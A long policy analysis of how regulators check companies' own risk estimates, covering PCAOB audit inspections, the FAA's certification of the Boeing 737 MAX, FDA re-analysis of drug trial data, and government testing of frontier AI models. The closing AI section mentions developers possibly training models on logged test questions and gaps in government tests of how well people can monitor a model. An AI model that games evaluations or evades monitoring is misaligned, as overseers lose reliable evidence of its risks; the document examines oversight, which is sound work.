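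George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a single year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance produced the fall from 20 to 8 percent at 1 in 14,000. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The board had dated the previous year's reports on the same day, but it dated these four over nine weeks, and it published no study explaining the improvement. Kramer admits that his suspicion is speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

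The odds he gives rule out luck but not a change in which audits the board inspected. The board picks most of them by risk, so a different idea of what is risky could change the rate even if neither the audits nor the inspectors' standards changed. The industry's explanation is that firms are fixing problems that earlier inspections found, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). Inspectors still faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), but that doesn't address Kramer's suspicion of leniency towards the biggest and most influential firms.

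In Gujarat, a sceptic could have settled a similar argument by sending another team to take samples, but an outsider here would need the audit files and the inspectors' draft findings.

### The board's position in 2026

The PCAOB is funded mostly by a yearly fee on public companies and brokers, so companies pay for the inspections through a common pool, much as in Gujarat, though they still pay their own auditors directly. The board's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and it expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of the year (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). Umesh (2026) reported in November that the board had approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

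In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

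The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. He said in June 2026 that the board currently picks "a non-statistical sample of audits" and draws conclusions about the whole firm from it, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. His criticism is reasonable, because even if Deloitte's 64 audits had been a random sample, three deficiencies would be compatible with a true deficiency rate of about 1 to 13 percent.

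But his remedy would take the board further from measuring the quality of audits, because a firm can have excellent procedures on paper, as Gujarat's audit scheme did, and still produce bad audits. The board could instead choose more of its audits at random, which would at least make its rates comparable from year to year. The board's structure still attracts reformers elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI companies.

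### Back-checks when the harm is rare

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could go to the same chimney within days and measure the same thing. Pollution varies, so one mismatch proves little, but repeat measurements were inexpensive enough for the researchers to collect many and see whether an auditor's readings were low on average. Regulators can't check a reactor's yearly chance of core damage this way, because a second team can't go to the plant and measure it.

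A regulator can still back-check some of the inputs. Suppose reactor owners claim that backup generators fail to start 1 percent of the time, but the true figure is 3 percent. The regulator orders 500 unannounced starts across many plants and investigates if ten or more fail. This test would wrongly flag an accurate claim about 3 percent of the time and miss the false one about 7 percent of the time. No such test exists for the chance that a crew fails to restore power in a real emergency, and in the earlier reactor example, changing that input alone lowered the finding from yellow to white. An owner who expected back-checks on the generators would have more reason to submit an optimistic estimate for the crew.

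Random assignment and central payment of assessors can be used even when there is nothing to measure. They would stop a company from choosing an assessor for finding low risks, which seems worthwhile even for very rare disasters. But there is no evidence from Gujarat that they work without back-checks.

The regulator could also ask a second assessor to repeat the whole risk estimate. That would expose an assessor whose figures were consistently lower than everyone else's, although it wouldn't show who was right. Paying for accuracy becomes risky if accuracy is judged by agreement with the second estimate. A Gujarat auditor's best way to match the back-check was to measure the pollution honestly, but an assessor paid to match another person's judgement does best by guessing what that person will write, which usually means staying close to the conventional figure. If that figure is too low,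 both assessors can earn a bonus by repeating it.

Finally, a regulator can look for estimates that cluster just below a limit, which requires no second measurement. The NRC could check whether owners' estimates for broken equipment tend to fall just below the threshold for the next colour. This method needs many estimates, and honest reporting can produce the same pattern, because a company that finds safety expensive may reduce its actual risk to just below the limit and no further. Duflo and colleagues considered that explanation for Gujarat's plants and could reject it only because they had the back-checks.

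## The Boeing 737 MAX and an estimate that did not ground the aircraft

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but when an American manufacturer designs an airliner, its own employees do much of the checking on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the fault behind the first would cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

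### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of companies such as Boeing sign off on aspects of an aircraft's design, according to Aerospace America. An FAA office in Seattle oversees the Boeing employees who do this work, but Boeing pays them.

The FAA says it couldn't itself do all the work it now delegates. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing so would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That would pay for checking whole aircraft designs, and an independent risk estimate for a few critical systems would cost far less. The NRC's risk models for the entire US reactor fleet cost about $5 million a year.

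The FAA also argues that it needs information from manufacturers. Stephen Dickson, who took over the agency in 2019, told the U.S. House of Representatives that good oversight depends on "fluid information flow" from the companies it regulates. He called delegation a privilege that a manufacturer has to earn.

### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wing already meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS measured the angle using one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and would start again five seconds after the pilot corrected the movement.

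Boeing rated an unintended activation of the MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. It also requires that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

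The lower rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance assumes they will recognise and respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but found no record of telling the FAA. The project's chief engineer said he learned of it only in 2020.

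In the final design, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have to undo about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took ten seconds would have to undo the full 2.5.

Boeing had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition. The more the MAX resembled earlier 737s, the less training airlines would have to buy for their pilots. Boeing removed MCAS from the flight manual, and many pilots first heard of it after the Indonesian crash.

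Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep, tightening turns. During flight tests, it expanded the system to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall in level flight. It had already analysed single and multiple failures by then, and did not redo the analysis. Its hazard table still showed the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing's engineers had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation.

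Soon after the first crash, Boeing changed its view of a design it had rated as safe enough in 2017. On November 15, 2018, its safety board ruled that a faulty sensor reading was a safety issue. The U.S. House of Representatives published the board's slides with the record of a 2019 hearing. According to the slides, repeated activations could overpower the pilot's control column, and the chance of losing the aircraft was above one in a billion per flight.

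### What the FAA accepted at certification

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers responsible for certifying the MAX were not told about changes to its flight controls, although FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of them (Courthouse News). A later report by the same office, summarised by HSToday, said the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The official who led the FAA's review of pilot training wrote that Boeing had presented MCAS as operating "'way' outside the normal operating envelope".

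So at certification the FAA had only the company estimate, and nobody there re-examined it when the design changed. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that none of the gaps in its analysis broke the rules. A draft FAA review in February 2019 reached the same conclusion, though it noted some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, is harsh on both organisations. But the inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so an audit of compliance alone would have passed MCAS.

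If the FAA had copied the four-second assumption into its own independent calculation, it would have missed the problem too. It might have caught the problem by testing that assumption. The FAA could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning and timed their responses. If one crew in ten would fail to recover, a test of 30 crews would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one failure. Pilots in a simulator expect trouble, so the real failure rate would probably be higher. Still, such a test is much easier to run than a test of how a reactor crew responds to a long power cut.

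### The estimate after the first crash

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash in Indonesia, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. By the time it finished its risk estimate on December 3, it had decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS.

The FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a standard way of estimating the danger from a fault in aircraft already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the basic formula:

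fleet risk = expected number of faults × chance that a fault leads to an accident × severity.

For the MAX, the first term covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. For severity, it assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus one bystander for every 20 people on board. It estimated that there would be 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS. These figures imply that the FAA expected roughly 1,500 false activations, or about one for every three aircraft over their working lives.

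The FAA produced this estimate itself but depended partly on the industry, because manufacturers can decide whether to give the agency some of the underlying data. The main US database for aviation safety also lacks worldwide operating data, and both MAX crashes happened outside the United States.

The weakest input was the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to recover from a false activation. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, pointed out that the FAA knew of two false activations when it made the estimate. The crew on the flight before the crash had recovered, but the next crew had not. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of seeing any failure in two attempts would be about 2 percent. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, however, and other crews may have coped without anyone noticing. The directive should also have helped later crews.

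### Why 15 predicted crashes did not ground the MAX

The FAA's guidelines call for corrective action when a fault would cause more than 0.02 fatal accidents over the remaining life of a fleet. The estimate for the MAX was 770 times that. It would still have been well over the guideline if the FAA had assumed that only 1 crew in 10,000 would fail, so the need for a fix did not depend on what anyone believed about pilots.

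The FAA decided separately, under different guidelines, whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime. Under the main guideline, a fault should cause no more than three expected deaths while it is being fixed. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and concluded in its worksheet that the risk until then was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations".

A rough calculation shows how the same estimate could support both conclusions. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. But few of those aircraft existed yet, so an average of 350 flying for the seven months until July would accumulate only about 200 aircraft-years, which gives a 2 percent chance of another crash. At 190 deaths per crash, that is about four expected deaths, close to the guideline of three.

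The decision to keep flying was much more sensitive to assumptions about crews than the decision to require a fix. The table shows the FAA's result scaled for other assumptions.

| Crews that fail to recover | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 |
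| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.1 |

At 1 in 10, the expected deaths before July would have been more than ten times the guideline. At 1 in 2, the share among the two known cases, the FAA should have expected about one more crash before the fix was ready, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed on March 10.

DeFazio argued that the FAA should have grounded the MAX as soon as it had the estimate, because he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast. The estimate of 15 crashes is less decisive than it sounds, because it covers a very large fleet over three decades. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, that is one crash per 28 million flight hours. This rate is far worse than one in a billion, but far below the FAA handbook's limit for carrying any passengers, a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The FAA therefore had a reason under its own guidelines to keep the aircraft flying,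 but it had chosen an optimistic input, and its method did not require it to try a more pessimistic one.

### The FAA's explanations

FAA officials gave several reasons for not grounding the aircraft. Dickson, who wasn't at the agency then, first said that it "really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. He later wrote that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The second account is more consistent with the estimate, which was about that exact fault.

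An FAA representative also said that analyses of this kind often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. That may be true in general, and an agency that grounded aircraft after every high estimate would ground many safe ones. But in this case the optimistic assumption about crews lowered the estimate.

The main explanation for letting the aircraft fly until the fix was that pilots are part of the system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that the agency relies on pilots "to do certain things". Boeing took the same position. In January 2019 it wrote that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed, and it proposed written training only. This repeated the assumption Boeing had made at certification. The FAA now had its own estimate, but it still had no independent evidence about how crews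 would react.

The inspector general found, with some reservations, that the FAA broadly followed its risk assessment process after the crashes (HSToday). The FAA told Fox Business that it had completed another estimate on March 12, 2019, based on the most likely scenario for the Ethiopian crash (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). It grounded the MAX the next day.

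### Tying an estimate to a decision

The failure at certification and the failure after the first crash need different remedies. Before 2017, the FAA had no independent check on Boeing's assumptions. In December 2018, it had its own high estimate of the risk, but no rule required it to ground the aircraft or refer the decision to the person who could ground it.

Only the head of the FAA can ground an airliner. The estimate went to a review board in Seattle, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he told DeFazio that the Indonesian crash was a "one-off". The FAA has refused to tell the House committee which of the agency's senior leaders knew of the estimate.

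The National Academies' reviewers disagree with giving the FAA's engineers a fixed risk threshold above which the agency must ground an aircraft, and they want the head of the agency to keep wide discretion. A threshold would also give anyone who wanted to avoid a grounding a reason to adjust the estimate's inputs. In the MAX estimate, they could have stayed below the threshold by assuming that pilots were slightly more likely to respond correctly.

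But discretion is of little use if the person who holds it never sees the estimate, because the aircraft keeps flying until someone decides to ground it. A rule could leave the choice with the head of the FAA but require a signed decision within a few days and ground the aircraft until that decision is made. It could also require analysts to show how much each doubtful input would have to change to alter the conclusion. For the MAX, they would have had to report that the case for flying depended on nearly 99 percent of crews coping.

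The Academies' reviewers found that the FAA's guidance had analysts compare a single risk estimate with the agency's risk guidelines, with no range of uncertainty. Analysts sometimes tested other assumptions, but the guidance did not require it. The handbook dated from 2011, and after a retirement, the agency had only one expert left in the method.

### Delegation since the crashes

A regulator that measures an input to its risk estimate also has to keep the company from influencing the measurement. The FAA returned the MAX to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. FAA Administrator Steve Dickson had promised not to delegate any of that approval to Boeing. But Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

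Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but not findings on critical design features until the agency has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. These provisions address what went wrong at certification but set no rule for what the FAA must do when its own risk estimate for an aircraft in service is high.

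In 2021, the inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* said it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight of Boeing's delegates could identify future high-risk problems. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the report. It renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 1, 2025. That year it also let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX aircraft to fly, a job FAA inspectors had taken over in 2019.

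## Drug regulators that re-analyse the company's raw data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to submit the results for each patient in their trials, and its statisticians analyse those results again. The FAA, by contrast, relied on Boeing's own analysis of MCAS when it certified the 737 MAX. The drug company still pays for and runs the trial, which can involve thousands of patients and last several years. The FDA gets its own estimate of the drug's benefits and harms for far less than a second trial would cost, but that estimate still depends on the company's measurements.

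The Japanese and Chinese regulators also require patient-level data, according to Busa, who writes for PHUSE, an association of clinical data specialists. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has traditionally not required it.

### What a second analysis can find

A company might report in its summary that 3 percent of patients in each group had a heart attack. The patient-level file shows which drug each patient took, when they started and stopped, and the date of every recorded illness. A reviewer can use the file to check the company's figure, then recalculate it while changing the company's analytical choices one at a time.

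Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take an older one. The company counts heart attacks only while patients are on their assigned drug, and reports 30 in each group. The raw data include another 12 heart attacks among patients who had stopped taking the new drug and 3 among those who had stopped the older one. Including these brings the totals to 42 and 33, so the risk appears 27 percent higher with the new drug. Both counts are correct, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. But a reviewer who saw only the company's summary wouldn't know to ask about the heart attacks that happened after patients stopped treatment.

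Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale School of Medicine, told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the FDA's reviews contain a lot of information that sometimes differs from what companies have summarised or published.

If the company had stopped following patients once they stopped taking the drug, those 15 later heart attacks would not be in the file, and no re-analysis could recover them. A reviewer also can't re-analyse a trial that the company withheld or never ran. Formindep (2026), a French campaign group, published a letter to the EMA's board about the first 234 drug trials that had to report results on the EU's new public registry. Of these, 116 reported on time, 20 reported late and 98 had not fully reported. Regulators may have seen some of the missing results privately, but outsiders can't tell which.

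### An FDA reviewer rereads the RECORD trial

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, is an example of a regulator checking the records behind a company's data. The EMA commissioned a trial of the drug's effects on the heart when it approved rosiglitazone in 2000, according to the BMJ article *Rosiglitazone* (2010). GSK sponsored the trial, called RECORD, which compared rosiglitazone with two standard treatments in 4,447 patients. In 2007, while RECORD was still running, two outside researchers pooled the results of many shorter trials and found more heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone. RECORD's final results, published in 2009, showed no overall increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease combined.

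RECORD was an open-label trial, meaning doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. A committee of specialists who didn't know this decided which illnesses counted as heart attacks or strokes, but it could judge only the cases that doctors at the trial sites reported.

In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, who led a team of medical reviewers at the FDA, read 549 of the case report forms on which the trial sites had recorded each patient's history. He found about four problems that favoured rosiglitazone for every one that counted against it, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. The problems included missing heart attacks or other outcomes, missing information and committee decisions he disagreed with. He also wrote that he would have rejected the trial's design as "inappropriate and biased" if anyone had consulted him beforehand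 (Medical Xpress (2010)).

Other FDA cardiology experts disagreed with Marciniak. *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010), in the trade publication Pink Sheet, traces the dispute partly to different views of how far the agency's reviewers should go in analysing data. That July, 12 of the 33 outside advisers voted to take the drug off the market, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*. The FDA kept it on sale but severely restricted who could prescribe and dispense it, and told GSK to commission an independent re-examination of RECORD. The pooled results also pointed to a risk, so Marciniak's findings were not the only reason for concern.

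### The independent re-examination

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group, did the work. A computer program searched GSK's data for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, while staff searched the case report forms by hand and asked the trial sites for more documents. Two doctors separately judged each of the resulting 2,210 possible events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and a larger panel decided the cases on which they disagreed.

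The table gives the number of patients with each outcome, first for rosiglitazone and then for the standard treatments. A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher rate of events on rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original count | Hazard ratio | Duke's count | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 and 56 | 1.14 | 68 and 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 and 63 | 0.72 | 50 and 63 | 0.79 |
| Death from heart disease, stroke or unknown cause | 60 and 71 | 0.84 | 88 and 96 | 0.90 |
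| Any of these | 154 and 165 | 0.93 | 181 and 188 | 0.95 |

Duke found 11 heart attacks and 11 strokes that the original committee had not counted. Twelve of the 22 were in the rosiglitazone group and 10 in the other. If the omissions had favoured the drug by Marciniak's ratio of four to one, the chance of finding 12 or fewer in the rosiglitazone group would have been less than 1 percent. This tests his claim only roughly, because his ratio also covered missing information and disputed judgements. But those problems should also have shifted the hazard ratios, which hardly moved.

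The re-examination also shows how easily a reviewer can find apparent errors in a sound analysis. Duke's doctors and the original committee disagreed about the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged. Many of these patients had cancer, and their records stopped months before they died. The original committee usually blamed the cancer, while Duke's doctors called the cause unknown. Anyone who rereads a large trial will find dozens of such cases. They suggest bias only if most of them favour the same treatment, and a reader who suspects the drug may unintentionally see more errors in the drug's favour.

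Preston Dunnmon, another FDA reviewer, told an advisory panel in June 2013 that he saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated RECORD's safety results, but Marciniak still disagreed (MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*). Twenty of the 26 panel members voted to loosen or remove the restrictions, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to Healio (2013). That November the FDA lifted the main restrictions, saying that its concern was "considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013)). It later dropped the rest of the safety programme.

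### How far the alarm was false

Marciniak's concern that RECORD had mishandled its recorded events appears to have been unfounded, but that doesn't prove that rosiglitazone is safe for the heart. Duke's figures are compatible with anything from 20 percent fewer heart attacks to 59 percent more. Only 128 patients had a heart attack, and the trial would have needed about 1,000 such patients to distinguish a 13 percent increase from chance.

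Duke also depended on the same records as everyone else. Its staff approached the trial sites, but many research teams had disbanded and some countries barred access to patients' files. Duke's doctors judged that 35 percent of the events had too little information for a confident decision, although excluding those events didn't change the conclusions. Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, thought the new result was unlikely to satisfy critics of the trial and the drug. Mahaffey and colleagues accept that nobody knows how many events the sites failed to report, and that they could not correct for biases from the open-label design.

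GSK paid for the re-examination, and three members of RECORD's original steering committee co-wrote the paper. One of them had chaired the committee whose decisions Duke was checking. These ties matter less because the FDA reviewed the plan in advance and the two groups compared their decisions only after Duke had finished.

Mahaffey and colleagues argued that the best way to settle the question would be a large trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A trial called TIDE had been studying the drug's effects on the heart until the FDA halted it.

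The episode is a reason for regulators to have a second team check an alarming re-analysis, using rules that everyone accepts before seeing the results. Here the check took three years, and the restrictions stayed in place throughout. Agreeing on a better design before the trial began would have been easier, because the doctors knew which drug each patient was taking and no later analysis could change that.

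### The European pilot

European assessors have worked mainly from companies' summaries and study reports, whose format doesn't let them re-analyse the results directly (GMP Compliance's *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*). They could ask for patient-level data but did not receive it routinely.

Even so, the EMA usually reached the same decision as the FDA. Their initial decisions matched for 91 percent of 107 applications between 2014 and 2016, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*. Where they differed, it was mostly because they had received different trial data or disagreed about whether the drug worked. The high level of agreement suggests that re-analysis seldom changes whether a drug is approved. But a company that plans to sell a drug in both markets knows that the FDA will check its data, so the EMA may have benefited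 from the FDA's checks without doing its own. Matching approvals also don't show whether the two agencies agreed about a drug's side effects.

In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer their patient-level data. National regulators and a contractor each analysed some of it. The interim report, EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83 percent saw added value for assessing drugs. Assessors had fewer questions for companies because they could answer some themselves, and they found statistical re-analysis most useful for complex or contentious applications. The extra work did not appear to harm the assessments, but the national agencies needed more statisticians, programmers and specialists in modelling how drugs act in the body.

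These opinions come from people who chose to take part, and they concern only companies that chose to share their data. The interim report doesn't say that re-analysis reversed any decision. A company with something to hide would presumably not have volunteered. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, lists uncooperative applicants among those whose data may need fuller analysis in future.

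The EMA has since extended the pilot and called it a success. It had selected 13 applications by December 2025 (EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)*, 2026). The agency now aims to receive patient-level data routinely from 2028 (Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*), when the EU's new pharmaceutical law is due to apply. It plans simple checks for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones, which would assign its scarce statisticians to the work where assessors found them most useful.

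### Who pays for the reviewers

Re-analysing every application takes a large staff. According to the FDA, industry fees and taxpayers' money paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees in its drug review programme in fiscal 2025, though not all of them are reviewers. The programme spent $1.36 billion in fees that year, more than the $1.3 billion the White House had proposed for all the agency's work on human drugs in fiscal 2014. Fees paid for just over half of that work in 2012, and the 2014 proposal would have raised their share to nearly two-thirds (Pink Sheet's *FDA's Budget Proposal*).

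Congress introduced the fees in 1992. In fiscal 2026 a company pays $4,682,003 to submit an application with clinical data, plus a yearly programme fee of $442,213, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

A regulator that depends on companies for its income may hesitate to upset them, but no single company has much influence over the FDA, because companies can't choose their reviewers or take their fees elsewhere. The FDA also calculates the total fee revenue it needs before setting the rates, with 20 percent coming from applications and 80 percent from yearly fees (Federal Register). Approving one more drug therefore mostly divides the same total among more fees and does little to raise the agency's income.

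The industry as a whole has more influence. The fee law expires every five years, next on September 30, 2027, and companies negotiate its replacement with the FDA before Congress votes. BIO (2026), a biotechnology lobby group, points out that without a renewal the agency would lose its authority to collect the fees. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that in the current talks the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in people abroad. By April 2026, the draft instead had a $2 million discount for companies that run those first tests in the United States. This shows that companies can change the terms of the fee deal, but it isn't evidence that they can change the FDA's decision on a drug.

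Fees can also distort what a regulator works on. By law, the FDA can use the fees only if its own spending on drug review stays above set levels. Agency sources told Pink Sheet (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*) that a House spending bill for 2026 might force the agency to cut other work to meet those levels.

Defenders of the fees reply that they pay for reviewers whom taxpayers would not otherwise fund. BIO credits them with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before Americans could get medicines already on sale elsewhere. But BIO's members want quick approvals, and speed doesn't show that the reviews are strict enough. The rosiglitazone case is better evidence of independence. Fees were already a large part of the FDA's budget when one of its reviewers publicly attacked a major company's trial and the agency restricted one of that company's best-selling drugs. But one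 case can't show how often reviewers hold back criticism.

Fees haven't protected the FDA's staffing from political decisions either. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut fee-funded posts (Pink Sheet's *User Fee-Funded Staff Would Drop In FY 2026 US FDA Budget*). A later proposal would give the agency $232 million more overall but reduce taxpayers' share of the funding, according to the National Law Review. If Congress agrees, the FDA will depend more on the fees just as it negotiates their renewal.

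## Governments testing frontier AI models

The FDA can demand a drug company's raw data because the company needs its approval to sell. An AI developer needs no such approval to release a general-purpose model in the European Union, Britain or the United States. EU officials can order a developer to let them test a model, but they have had that power only since August 2026. The British and American institutes that have done most of the government testing need the developer's consent. Their tests mostly measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm.

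### The EU's power to test models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk" in the Act). The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the main testing power in the EU's AI Act. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses access faces a fine. Fines for providers of these models can reach €15 million or 3 percent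 of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the testers do. With those logs, a developer could read the test questions and might train its next model to do well on them, much as a bank that knew the Fed's models could choose assets to suit them.

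In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. Article 92 allows the AI Office to test models, but doesn't require it to do so or to quantify the risk.

Before August 2026, the European Commission could not require AI companies to give it access to their models. By May, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking capabilities, without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models.

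In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set, sent to developers, covered the security of their models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, these requests are legally binding, and a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. In October, the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

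A request for information gets the regulator only the company's own account. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission says it is building secure test environments for this purpose. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had completed a test under Article 92.

### Risk criteria in the Code of Practice

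A developer can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers should estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in numbers or with a rating such as "moderate".

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. The Code requires its signatories to include capability thresholds, which are measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The criteria must also allow a safety margin. Signatories may add risk estimates to the tiers, as risk thresholds, but don't have to.

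Under the Code, developers should also have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a public search found nobody suitable. Developers appoint the evaluators themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules, and the Code doesn't provide for back-checks. The AI Office could carry out back-checks by using Article 92 to repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests.

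### Access by consent in Britain and the United States

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) as a research body with no legal power to demand access to a model. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as "voluntary collaborations". Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, which isn't a regulator. CAISI's first agreements with the same two companies, in 2024, were also voluntary, and developers can refuse to work with either institute.

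A developer can also cooperate but allow less time or access than the testers want. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI could not complete some of its tests of how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable release at the time. AISI said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

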